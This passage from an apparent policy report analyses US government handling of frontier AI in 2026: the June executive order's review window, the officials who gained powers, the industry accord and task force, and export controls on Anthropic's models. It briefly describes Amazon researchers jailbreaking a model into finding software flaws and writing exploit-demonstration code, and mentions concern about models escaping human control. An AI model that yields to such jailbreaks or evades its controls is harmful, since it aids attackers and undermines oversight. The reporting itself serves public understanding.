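Trump gave his approval that night, and aides drafted the final language on Tuesday morning. Industry sources told Axios that negotiations were still going on then. Trump signed the order in private, and the legal website Lawfare had published a summary by 12:48 p.m. Duncan and Zakrzewski point out that he often invites reporters to watch him sign executive orders. The White House did not explain the change, though a private signing avoided asking the same executives to fly in again after the May cancellation.

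Also on Tuesday, Anthropic announced that it had invited another 150 organisations to use Mythos. Officials had asked the company in April to hold off on expanding access.

### The two texts side by side

Politico published a seven-page draft on 22 May, the day after the cancelled signing (Cai, 2026, *Trump's unsigned AI executive order*). PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that worked from Politico's copy, quotes the clause on the review window, the most disputed point, in the same words as the version Gizmodo printed. The Federal Register published the signed text as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

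| Part of the order | May draft | June order |
|---|---|---|
| Defence of government networks (Section 2) | Pentagon, CISA and others to act within 30 days | Same |
| Clearinghouse (Section 2) | Treasury to form it within 30 days | Same |
| Threshold for a covered frontier model (Section 3) | Classified; the NSA director decides | Same |
| Officials consulted on the threshold and the review (Section 3) | Chief of staff, through the National Cyber Director; president's science adviser; director of NIST | Same, but with the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST |
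| Review window (Section 3) | Up to 90 days before release to "other trusted partners" | Up to 30 days before release to "other trusted partners" |
| Choice of trusted partners (Section 3) | Developer and government together | Same |
| Disclaimer about mandatory licensing (Section 3) | Included | Same, word for word |
| Prosecution of people who use AI to break into computers (Section 4) | Attorney general to make it a priority | Same |

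The remaining differences are copy edits. For example, the signed order replaces "U.S. Government" with "Federal Government" and fixes a numbering mistake in the list that contains the review window.

Naming Commerce Secretary Lutnick in the order was a small change. NIST belongs to his department, so he could already tell its director what to say when the Treasury and the security agencies asked for advice. Being named gave him a claim to be consulted himself, which may have mattered to a department fighting to keep its lead in testing models. It gave him no decisions to make, and the order still does not mention CAISI, the office that did the testing. None of the reports on the bargaining identifies who asked for the change.

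### What the review window runs back from

Published accounts differ on when the 30 days end. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and WIRED say they end at public release. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026), says they end at the release to trusted partners, as do CSIS and the Post.

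The law firm is right. The government can have access to the models for up to 30 days before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The May draft used the same words with a different number of days, so both windows end when the partners get the model. The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner that gets the model before the rest.

Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 31 October. The 30-day gap is an assumption, because neither text sets a length for the partner stage. The table shows the earliest date the government could get the model under each window, and the date the mistaken reading would give.

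| Review window | Earliest government access, counted from partner release | Earliest government access if counted from public release |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days (May draft) | 3 July | 2 August |
| 30 days (June order) | 1 September | 1 October |
| 14 days (some in the industry) | 17 September | 17 October |

Under the June order, officials would have all of September to test the model before any bank or power company received it, and the public would get it 60 days after the government did. Under the May draft, the public could have waited 120 days after the government received it.

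Under the mistaken reading, a 30-day window would give officials the model on the same day as the partners. Officials would have no time to test it first, so they could hardly use test results to help choose who should receive it. With a 14-day window, they would get the model more than two weeks after the partners.

The cut from 90 days to 30 matters more to developers. If a model were ready on 1 September, a full review under the May draft would have kept it from the developer's partners until 30 November, whereas under the June order they could have it on 1 October.

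The two readings could give the same date if a developer skipped the partner stage and released a model straight to the public. The order does not cover that case, but public release would be the natural date to count from.

*Trump ai executive order* (2026) repeats a New York Times account in which the earlier version let companies share models 14 to 90 days before release, but the leaked draft has no minimum. The Times may have seen another version, or someone may have combined the 14 days the industry wanted with the draft's 90.

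### What the order let each official do

The Treasury kept both jobs from the May draft, forming the clearinghouse and working with the NSA and CISA to build the classified test and the voluntary review. Morrison Foerster calculates that the 60-day deadline for the test and the review falls on 1 August. The order lists the Treasury first but does not put it in charge of the NSA or CISA, and it has no rule for settling disagreements about how the review should work. It also gives the Treasury no new money, since everything in the order depends on funds Congress has already provided.

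The NSA director makes the only decision in Section 3 assigned to a single official, but the clause is loosely worded. The agencies are to "determine the threshold" above which a model is covered, and the director is to make "such a determination". Read literally, this lets the director set the threshold. Duncan and Zakrzewski, like many others, understood it to include deciding whether a particular model is above the threshold. The difference may not matter much in practice, because whoever sets the threshold and understands the classified test will usually know whether a given model is above it.

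Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. Bessent and Lutnick are not on that list. Bessent helped design the process but had no formal say in which models it would cover, so the order can only partly have made him the government's AI regulator.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that, because the threshold is classified, the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. Dean Ball, the former White House AI adviser, called the secrecy a mistake. He argued that even most researchers would not know whether they were crossing the threshold, and that the public and the laboratories' employees "have a right to know how this works". The usual argument for secrecy is that publishing a test of hacking skills would help attackers and let developers train their models to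 score just below the threshold. The order partly addresses Ball's objection by letting developers ask whether a model still in development is covered. This helps companies plan but does not help outsiders judge whether officials are being consistent.

The secrecy is awkward for Sacks too. In his post endorsing the order, he wrote that "bureaucratic mission creep is always a danger" and that people should monitor it closely. The most likely form of mission creep is a threshold that gradually drops to cover ordinary models, and outsiders cannot monitor that because the threshold is secret.

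The chief of staff's power was the weakest of the three. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to consult the chief of staff "through the National Cyber Director" while they built the test and the review. CSIS took this as a sign that the order favoured political over technical expertise. Naming a political manager in a clause about measuring AI models is unusual, but the clause did not give the chief of staff a veto, and the May draft had the same words. A chief of staff who controls access to the president also needs such a clause less than almost anyone else in government. The role belonged to the office, not to Wiles personally, so it passed to Stephen Miller in November.

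None of these officials gained the power to stop a release. Neither text specifies what should happen if the NSA finds during a review that a model is seriously dangerous. Officials could ask the developer to wait and could influence the choice of trusted partners, but the developer could still release the model on the planned date.

### Who won

Lawfare's summary, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) both called the text "nearly identical" to the leaked draft. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) wrote that the core of the draft had "survived intact". These descriptions of the wording are correct, but they are less useful as a guide to the order's effects, because the administration had changed the number that companies cared about most.

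Bessent said much the same in his Senate testimony. After Senator Warner complained that the White House had watered down the earlier draft, Bessent replied that "the only difference in the draft was 90 to 30 days". His words fit the review window, although FedScoop took them as a claim about the deadline for creating the clearinghouse. The transcript shows that he did not mention the clearinghouse in that answer, so there is no good reason to think he had confused the two figures or was making the order sound stricter than the draft. His statement was correct except that it left out the change involving the commerce secretary.

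But Bessent's reply does not show that the order was as strong as the draft. Sacks had called the same change "a game changer" the day before. Bessent wanted senators to believe that his plan had survived, and Sacks wanted the technology industry to believe that his intervention had been worthwhile. Sacks's description is more accurate for a company deciding whether to take part, since losing one month is much easier to plan around than losing three, while Bessent's is more accurate for a bank waiting to become a trusted partner, because the route to early access had not changed.

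Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance who is now at the lobbying firm BGR Group, wrote in a note to clients that Sacks had perhaps "won the battle of delaying the executive order, but he lost the war" (BGR Group, 2026). He called the shorter window "a minor win for the tech industry" but pointed out that the government would still set the standard for covered models and help choose the partners. The fear that a voluntary system would become mandatory also remained.

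Cooksey's verdict that Sacks lost is right if Sacks wanted no order at all, but the evidence about his aims is mixed. Before the cancelled signing, he reportedly told officials that he could live with the draft but wanted a shorter window, and by that measure he got what he asked for. He also told Trump that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, and the June order did nothing new about that. Cooksey is right that Sacks lost on this objection, which seems to be the one he cared about most in principle.

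CSIS reached nearly the opposite conclusion, writing in its headline that accelerationists "Still Rule the Roost". Its researchers argued that the order might not change how developers dealt with the government, because the largest ones had already agreed to testing by CAISI. They also saw the delay and the softer text as evidence of technology executives' influence over the White House.

Their argument about existing practice is strong, but it applies almost equally to the draft that Wiles and Bessent wanted Trump to sign in May. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported that draft, called it "about as modest a frontier-AI intervention" as the government could put on paper. CSIS was comparing the order with a licensing system like the one Hassett had floated, and Cooksey with having no order. Supporters of compulsory testing, who did not include Wiles and Bessent, lost in both May and June.

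Of the two sides that bargained, Wiles and Bessent got more. They gave up 60 days of a voluntary window but kept the clearinghouse, the classified test and the government's role in choosing partners. A person familiar with the matter told WIRED that the order also freed Bessent to explore a similar framework with China, after those talks were held up while the administration settled its policy at home. Sacks got a shorter wait for the companies and showed that he could still stop a signing from outside the White House.

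## The near-daily meetings and what came of them

The June order dealt only with models that are good at hacking. Over the summer, senior officials met almost every day to discuss a wider set of dangers, and between July and October the administration announced or drafted several new measures. Of these, the clearinghouse came from the June order, and the confidential model reviews probably did too. There is no public evidence of which meeting, if any, led to the other measures.

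### What is known about the meetings

The main source is a Wall Street Journal story, which the Hindustan Times also carried. It reported on 17 September that senior officials had met almost daily "in recent months" to plan possible guardrails. The phrase gives no starting date. Even three meetings a week from mid-June would have made about 40 by then, a lot of time for people this senior to spend on a subject the president was dismissing in public.

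There is no public list of who attended. By June, the two key architects of Trump's first AI agenda were moving on, according to Axios. Sacks had stepped back from daily work, and Sriram Krishnan, another Silicon Valley investor, was preparing to leave. Wiles filled the gap. The Information reported that she coordinated the departments and agencies that worked on AI, so she probably oversaw the meetings. Bessent and Cairncross are also likely participants, because the Journal's story described both as pressing Trump for a stronger stance.

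According to accounts of the meetings, the NSA, the CIA and the Department of Health and Human Services served as advisers. The officials discussed attacks on power grids and water systems, the use of AI to make biological weapons, and models that act outside human control. The health department's role makes sense because it funds much of the country's research on dangerous pathogens and works with hospitals. The Energy Department and the Environmental Protection Agency, which lead federal work on protecting the grid and water systems, are not among the named advisers, though the list may be incomplete.

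Much of this went beyond the June order. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone grow a dangerous virus would fall below the order's threshold, so the government would have no claim under it to see the model early. Officials who wanted a similar process for biological weapons or loss of control would have to widen the order or write a new one.

Officials may also have worried about the economy. Raw Story's *Trump frantically papers over disputes in his White House* (2026), which summarises a New York Times article, reported a private debate in the administration about whether AI could destabilise the economy, though that debate may have taken place at other meetings.

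Nobody has published minutes, and the public may have to wait years for any that exist. The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's closest staff while he is in office. Their records open to requests five years after he leaves, which would be January 2034, and he can restrict some of them for up to 12 years. People could request notes kept by the Treasury or the health department sooner, but agencies may withhold internal deliberations, and anything from the NSA or the CIA is likely to be classified.

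It is also unclear what the officials decided, if anything. A near-daily meeting can be where a chief of staff settles disputes between departments, or a short call in which each department reports what it is doing. We also don't know who disagreed with whom, though some dissent is very likely because departments were fighting over AI policy throughout these months.

### The clearinghouse in July

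In mid-July the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software flaws. This was the clearinghouse that the June order required the Treasury to form by 2 July. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report, says the group fulfilled Trump's order. The leaked May draft already included the clearinghouse, so officials had planned it before the near-daily meetings could have had much influence.

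The group was meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's work. Suppose 20 companies scan the same free software library with a model like Mythos, and each reports the same flaw. The few volunteers who maintain the library must then read 20 reports before they can write one patch. A clearinghouse can merge the reports, check that the flaw is real and decide how urgent it is.

Cairncross told reporters that the group included developers of open-source AI models, though he did not name any. Their involvement matters because a company cannot take back a model that people have downloaded, as it could restrict one running on its own computers after discovering a problem. The clearinghouse cannot delay a release, so if it learns that an open model is about to come out, it has a firm deadline for getting patches ready.

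Cairncross's part in the announcement is a little surprising, since the order put the Treasury in charge and gave his office only a consulting role. He and Bessent may have agreed on who would speak for the group, or they may still have been competing over it.

### The confidential framework in August

The June order set a deadline of 1 August for the classified test and the voluntary review of new models. On 5 August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures. Government Executive ran the article two days later as *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*, describing a process that could influence how companies develop and use advanced AI. The timing suggests this process was the review the order had called for. A July incident involving OpenAI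 and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, would have given both sides another reason to finish quickly.

The framework's terms are confidential, so outsiders know its outline mainly from the June order. They don't know how long a typical review takes, who receives the results or what officials do if a model performs alarmingly well.

Even if the test itself should stay secret, knowing how long a review lasts or how disagreements are handled probably wouldn't help an attacker. Companies may have wanted to keep those terms private for commercial reasons, and officials may have wanted room to change them. But the secrecy makes it hard for Congress to judge whether the government treats companies equally. Lawmakers were already calling the administration's strategy "ad-hoc", as Tucker reported in the same article, and technology companies were offering ideas for keeping their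 federal contracts.

By early October officials had reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026). The Commerce Department was managing the reviews, although the June order had assigned the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to build the process and did not mention Commerce's testing office, CAISI. The simplest explanation is that the other agencies let CAISI do the work because it already had the staff and the agreements with companies. Curi could also be describing reviews under CAISI's older agreements, in which case the August framework might be separate. Either way, Commerce kept a large part of the role it had seemed likely to lose in May.

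The office was ill-equipped to do the job independently. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported from the same Associated Press investigation.

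Closer contact with the White House could help if worrying test results reached senior officials faster. But an informal arrangement may leave no record of who influenced a finding. Suppose the testers conclude that a model should stay limited to trusted partners for another month, and the company's chief executive complains to the president. If the testers then change their minds, nobody outside can tell whether they found new evidence or gave in. Published research would have let other experts check their methods.

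### The draft order for an industry regulator

The administration also considered letting the industry regulate itself through a formal body. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organisation for companies that make the most advanced models. Two people had seen a draft. The proposed body was modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

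FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation funded by brokers' fees. It writes rules for brokers, inspects their offices and can fine, suspend or expel them. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves its rules and hears appeals against its penalties. The arrangement lets people who understand the business do most of the supervision, and it costs taxpayers little. Critics of such bodies worry that members will write easy rules for themselves, or strict ones that keep out new competitors.

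An AI version would have some of the same attractions. The companies know much more about their models than officials do, and they can pay specialists far more than a government salary. A body with its own staff could update its tests every few weeks, while a federal agency often needs a year or more to change a rule.

The cause of the delay is unconfirmed, but the draft faced at least two serious obstacles, one of them legal. FINRA is powerful because Congress requires almost every broker that deals with the public to join. An executive order cannot impose that duty on AI companies, so the new body would have had to rely on voluntary membership, and a company that disliked a ruling could have left. Even FINRA's powers are under challenge. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits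 what a private body can do on the government's behalf.

A voluntary body would have been closer to the American system of film ratings. No law makes a studio submit a film for a rating, but many cinemas are reluctant to show unrated films, so most large studios submit them. That system works without the government, but it is also an example of the de facto licensing Sacks feared.

The other obstacle was political. Curi named Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael among the officials wary of new regulation that could reduce competition between AI companies. An organisation run by the largest developers would obviously invite that criticism. Bessent, whose department works with financial regulators, was probably more comfortable with the idea, but his position on the draft is unknown.

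### The September argument over slowing down

The administration's public position in September was much less cautious than its private work. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had become one of the most outspoken advocates of slowing AI development, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump rejected Amodei's call on 13 September and the next day described fears of AI destroying humanity as a hoax. Sacks replied that companies could slow down voluntarily but should not expect an antitrust waiver.

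The waiver matters because American law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce. Anthropic can legally decide by itself to wait six months before training its next model, but if it agrees with OpenAI and Google that all three will wait, the Justice Department could sue them. Customers could also sue, and can claim three times their losses. A promise from the administration not to sue would not stop customers or the states from suing. For stronger protection, the companies would need an act of Congress or a formal agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a government-approved plan.

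Sacks's position therefore allowed companies to slow down individually, the kind of slowdown they are least likely to choose. A company that waits alone loses customers and perhaps researchers to its rivals, and the rivals' models still reach the public on time. If companies waited together, no single company would bear all the losses, which is why supporters of a slowdown want coordination.

But Sacks had a fair point about the risks of a waiver. An agreement among the three leading companies to release fewer models is also what a cartel would want. The companies could keep charging for their existing products, save the cost of training new ones and ask the government to restrain any smaller company that tried to catch up. Officials would need a way to check that the companies were using the delay for safety work, and would have to decide when it should end. Sacks already suspected Anthropic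 of using safety rules against competitors, so he was unlikely to trust it with an exemption.

The private meetings and Trump's public statements do not necessarily contradict each other. An official can oppose a general slowdown and still want hospitals to patch their systems before a dangerous model comes out, which was roughly Bessent's view. The meetings are harder to reconcile with Trump's claim that the only guardrail the country needed was its president. If he meant it literally, his aides were spending much of their summer preparing measures he thought unnecessary, but they had reason to carry on if it was campaign language.

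### The accord of 29 September

About two weeks later, Trump invited the heads of leading AI companies to the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. Amodei, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk signed it, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) reported that the signing came as calls for tighter guardrails were growing.

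The accord has four voluntary steps. Rugaber and colleagues describe three requirements. Each company is to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent outside auditor assess whether they work, and form a board committee to study the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that the standards include protection against AI systems gaining access they should not have.

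The accord and the stalled draft order both relied on the industry to supervise itself, but the accord is much weaker than a body like FINRA.

| | FINRA | September accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to take part | Almost every broker that deals with the public | Companies that choose to sign |
| Who sets the standards | FINRA, with the SEC's approval | Each company, for its own controls |
| Who checks | FINRA's inspectors | Internal auditors and an outside auditor |
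| Who hears about failures | FINRA and the SEC | A committee of the company's board |
| Penalty for breaking the rules | Fines, suspension or expulsion | No legal penalty; Trump called the accord "morally binding" |

The weakest part is that the company designs the controls the auditor reports on. An auditor may truthfully find that a company follows its own procedures even if those procedures are poor. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they audit pay them, but they work to common accounting standards. No equivalent standards exist yet for AI.

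Scott Kupor, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, defended this approach. He and other officials told Curi that outside audits and reports to boards have serious consequences under securities law. The argument has some merit. If an auditor tells the board that a model can escape its controls, and the company then tells investors that its safeguards are sound, both investors and the SEC can sue for fraud. Directors who have seen the report cannot easily claim they didn't know about the risk.

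However, securities law protects investors. A company that discloses in its filings that its model might help someone attack a water plant has met its duty to shareholders, even if it then releases the model. The people who depend on the plant have no similar protection. The accord would be more useful if companies had to report serious findings to the government. Trump has left that possible, since the accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its steps into law.

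Amodei signed but was cautious, telling reporters that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Musk and Zuckerberg also signed, though it is unproven that either helped stop the May draft. The steps described in the reports put auditors and directors in charge. They do not offer government testers early access to models, the part of the May draft that had caused the most trouble.

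The public evidence does not show whether Wiles's near-daily meetings had any role in the accord. They may have helped persuade Trump that he needed to do something visible before the midterm elections. He also had a simpler reason to act, since he was supporting more data centres, which voters in both parties had opposed. The White House presented the event as an answer to Americans' fears about AI.

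### The task force in October

Trump told reporters at the signing that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force"; he preferred the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, lists Kupor, Michael and Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as members. The group was to report to Trump and Wiles, and to consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure operators as well as AI companies.

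Clayton ran the SEC during Trump's first term, so he supervised FINRA and knew how self-regulation works under a government agency. That experience could help if officials return to the stalled draft, but no outlet has reported that he supports it. Ferguson's place on the task force is relevant to the September argument because his commission enforces antitrust law alongside the Justice Department, and he would be one of the people companies would ask for permission to slow down together.

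In May, Politico described Michael as wanting "greater barriers" around models like Mythos, but Curi later grouped him with Sacks as someone wary of a slowdown. His position had apparently changed, although he may have wanted all along to keep American models from China without slowing their development at home, which would fit both descriptions. Knowing that an official is called a "hawk" is therefore little help in predicting whether he would support a review of new models.

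The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, starting a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends on 12 February 2027. The members agreed to commission a report on risk in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and the control and accountability of models.

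These areas closely match the dangers that officials had discussed over the summer. The overlap is the best evidence that the near-daily meetings influenced the task force, but it is circumstantial. Many governments and researchers divide the risks of AI in much the same way, so Clayton's group could have arrived at the list independently.

Who would write the report may matter more than the list. The task force assigned the report to the president's council of advisers on science and technology, which Sacks co-chairs with Kratsios. Sacks, who in May had to phone the president at the last minute to influence the order, now had a formal role in preparing the assessment on which the next recommendations would be based. Wiles and Bessent had secured a study of the risks they worried about, but a critic of their approach would help describe how serious those risks were.

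An advisory council is more open than a private meeting of officials because federal law generally requires it to announce its meetings and keep records that the public can inspect. It can close sessions that involve classified material, but its report could still give outsiders their first chance to examine the evidence behind the administration's plans.

Kupor told Curi that officials should not base rules on "a static set of knowledge", because the rules could quickly become out of date. He suggested that the task force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. Bank regulators would handle AI in banks and health regulators would handle AI in hospitals, so each could use what it already knows. But frontier models are general-purpose, and if no agency is responsible for the model itself, each could reasonably expect another to notice a dangerous new ability. The June order had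 already given Kupor's department a small part in the response to Mythos by requiring it to expand a programme that places cybersecurity specialists in federal agencies.

### Who has led AI policy since Wiles

On 6 November, three days after the midterm elections, Trump announced that Stephen Miller would replace Wiles as chief of staff. Miller, known mainly for his work on immigration, took over the following Monday, and Wiles moved to another role. The Information later reported that the White House was trying to fill a "void" on AI and cyber policy.

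It is not known whether the near-daily meetings continued under Miller. They had no published charter or budget, so he could end them without announcing it. The task force was better protected because it had a charter and a deadline, and its reporting line to the chief of staff passed to Miller. Wiles's role in getting departments to work together was harder to transfer because it had depended on her relationships with them and with Trump.

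Cairncross, another person who knew the history, left two weeks later. Axios reported that he had been involved in key AI decisions and had held technical meetings with Anthropic after the Commerce Department imposed export controls on its models in June. His former head of policy, Thomas Lind, had joined OpenAI in October.

Clayton gained the most formal authority. Matishak reported on 20 November that Kirsten Davies of the Pentagon had become acting National Cyber Director, but Clayton held the post by 24 November, according to *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026). Trump planned to nominate Davies for the permanent job, and Clayton intended to serve until the Senate confirmed her. In the meantime he was AI czar, head of the task force, director of national intelligence and acting cyber director.

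This could make decisions faster. A senior official told Sabin that the jobs overlapped, and Clayton would have fewer people to persuade than Wiles did. But it weakened a check in the June order. The NSA's director must consult the National Cyber Director before deciding which models the review covers. Clayton was now the official to be consulted, and he also oversaw the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA also had to go through him to consult Miller about the review.

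CISA, whose director the NSA must also consult, was short of staff and had only an acting head. Trump's nominee to lead it, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir, faced opposition from senators in both parties. To recover from earlier cuts, the agency was putting about 400 candidates through hiring or security checks and planned at least 600 more hires. A former senior cyber official told Sabin that because of constant turnover the country had "no cyber leadership team in place". That was an exaggeration, since Clayton held four jobs. A second former official said more specifically that the administration might "cede the narrative back to the companies".

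Bessent, the Treasury secretary, was the most senior backer of the May draft who still held the same job. He was not among the task force members named in October. Democrats were due to take control of the Senate in January, so if Davies's nomination stalled, Clayton could still be acting cyber director when the task force's 120 days ran out.

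## Whether voluntary review becomes compulsory and slows companies down

Sacks had predicted that voluntary review would become a de facto licence and slow American companies down. Ten days after Trump signed the June order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreigner could use its two newest models, and the company took both offline. Sacks defended the decision.

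### Amazon's warning and Lutnick's letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. The two share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including smaller AI systems called classifiers that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use it.

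Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. They got Fable to point out several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could use one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*.

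Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. A White House official told Politico that the administration had begged Anthropic "for hours", while the Washington Post reported that the company had 90 minutes to take the models down. *Vibe-decoding the White House-Anthropic fight over Fable* (Nguyen, 2026) compares the two accounts and concludes that it was still unclear what had happened. Sacks said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that it refused because it "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him and gives the time of the letter as 5:21 p.m.

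The letter, signed by Lutnick, covered every foreign national anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. It threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failing to comply, the Miami Herald reported. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours.

The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous the jailbreak was. Sacks said it gave users a working cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had uncovered only minor flaws, and later tried the same tasks on other models. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, found the same vulnerabilities, and even Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but it also reported that the government's own testers at CAISI had tested its old and new safeguards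 and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Officials did not have those results on 12 June. A company that knew Anthropic well had warned them about a product that anyone could use, and waiting two weeks for tests would also have been risky.

### The legal power Lutnick used

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get an export licence, immediately and without public consultation. The department has often sent such letters to stop sales of chip technology to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies two grounds in the letter to Anthropic. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports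 that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Neither ground fits the case well. Customers use Fable over the internet, and the model stays on its servers. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that giving someone remote access to software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought Commerce lacked that power. According to an essay for the Harvard Law Review, the rule on military intelligence also applies to a defined set of countries, while Lutnick's letter covered the whole world.

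Rozenshtein was more sympathetic, and thought the legal framework was at least plausible on its face, unlike the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. But he doubted that the framework could justify a ban on all foreign access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside, and members of Congress questioned its legal basis in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision had neither gone through nor needed an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

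Lutnick could have sent the same letter without Trump's June order on AI, because Congress had passed the export control law eight years earlier.

### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos, but Fable stayed offline. Four days later he wrote to the company that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Customers regained access to Fable on 1 July.

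By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, although it also blocked harmless requests from programmers more often. The company had also promised to give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work alongside the government's testers, and set aside computing power for their research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments.

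Anthropic described some of this as work it was already doing, and it did not oppose regulation. Two days before the letter arrived, Dario Amodei had called for mandatory testing and for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Even so, Anthropic's promise of early access was not freely volunteered, because officials were keeping its best product off the market when it made the promise.

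### The limits on GPT-5.6

Hegseth celebrated the controls on Anthropic, and some observers suspected that the administration was punishing a political enemy. Two weeks later, the offices of Cairncross and Kratsios asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners, which makes punishment less likely to be the whole explanation. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source said officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

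OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for about a month. It expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it did not expect the government to approve each customer. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly, writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, and added that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

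CAISI carried out more tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the green light, and the public launch followed on 9 July. A White House official disputed the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" because decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies".

This was legally correct, since officials had only made a request. But they made it while Fable was still offline, and OpenAI could see what might happen if it refused.

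### Licensing or improvisation

Several commentators argued in June that the voluntary system was already compulsory in practice. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued that the June order had set up involuntary licensing, and cited the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute told Politico that the vetting was "not voluntary at all", and the institute reprinted his remarks in *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks* (2026). Dean Ball wrote that frontier companies "do need an explicit green light from the government now".

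The events also fit Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning in May that a White House without an orderly process would improvise under pressure and overreach. Lutnick acted within days, on disputed facts, against one company. The review that the June order called for did not exist yet, so it could not have become compulsory. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed a lack of preparation and expert staff for what he called an "almost vibes-based system". PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) quotes him alongside a trade group that wanted a formal process to replace one-off licences.

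Improvisation better explains Anthropic's case, mainly because the controls rested on a separate legal power. Officials had also pressed the company to hold back Mythos in April, before either version of the order existed. The cancelled signing was not to blame, because the May draft gave agencies 60 days to build the review. If Trump had signed it on 21 May, they would have had until 20 July, but Lutnick's letter went out on 12 June. A finished process might not have prevented the letter either, because people keep finding jailbreaks after a model's release and the order covers only what happens before release.

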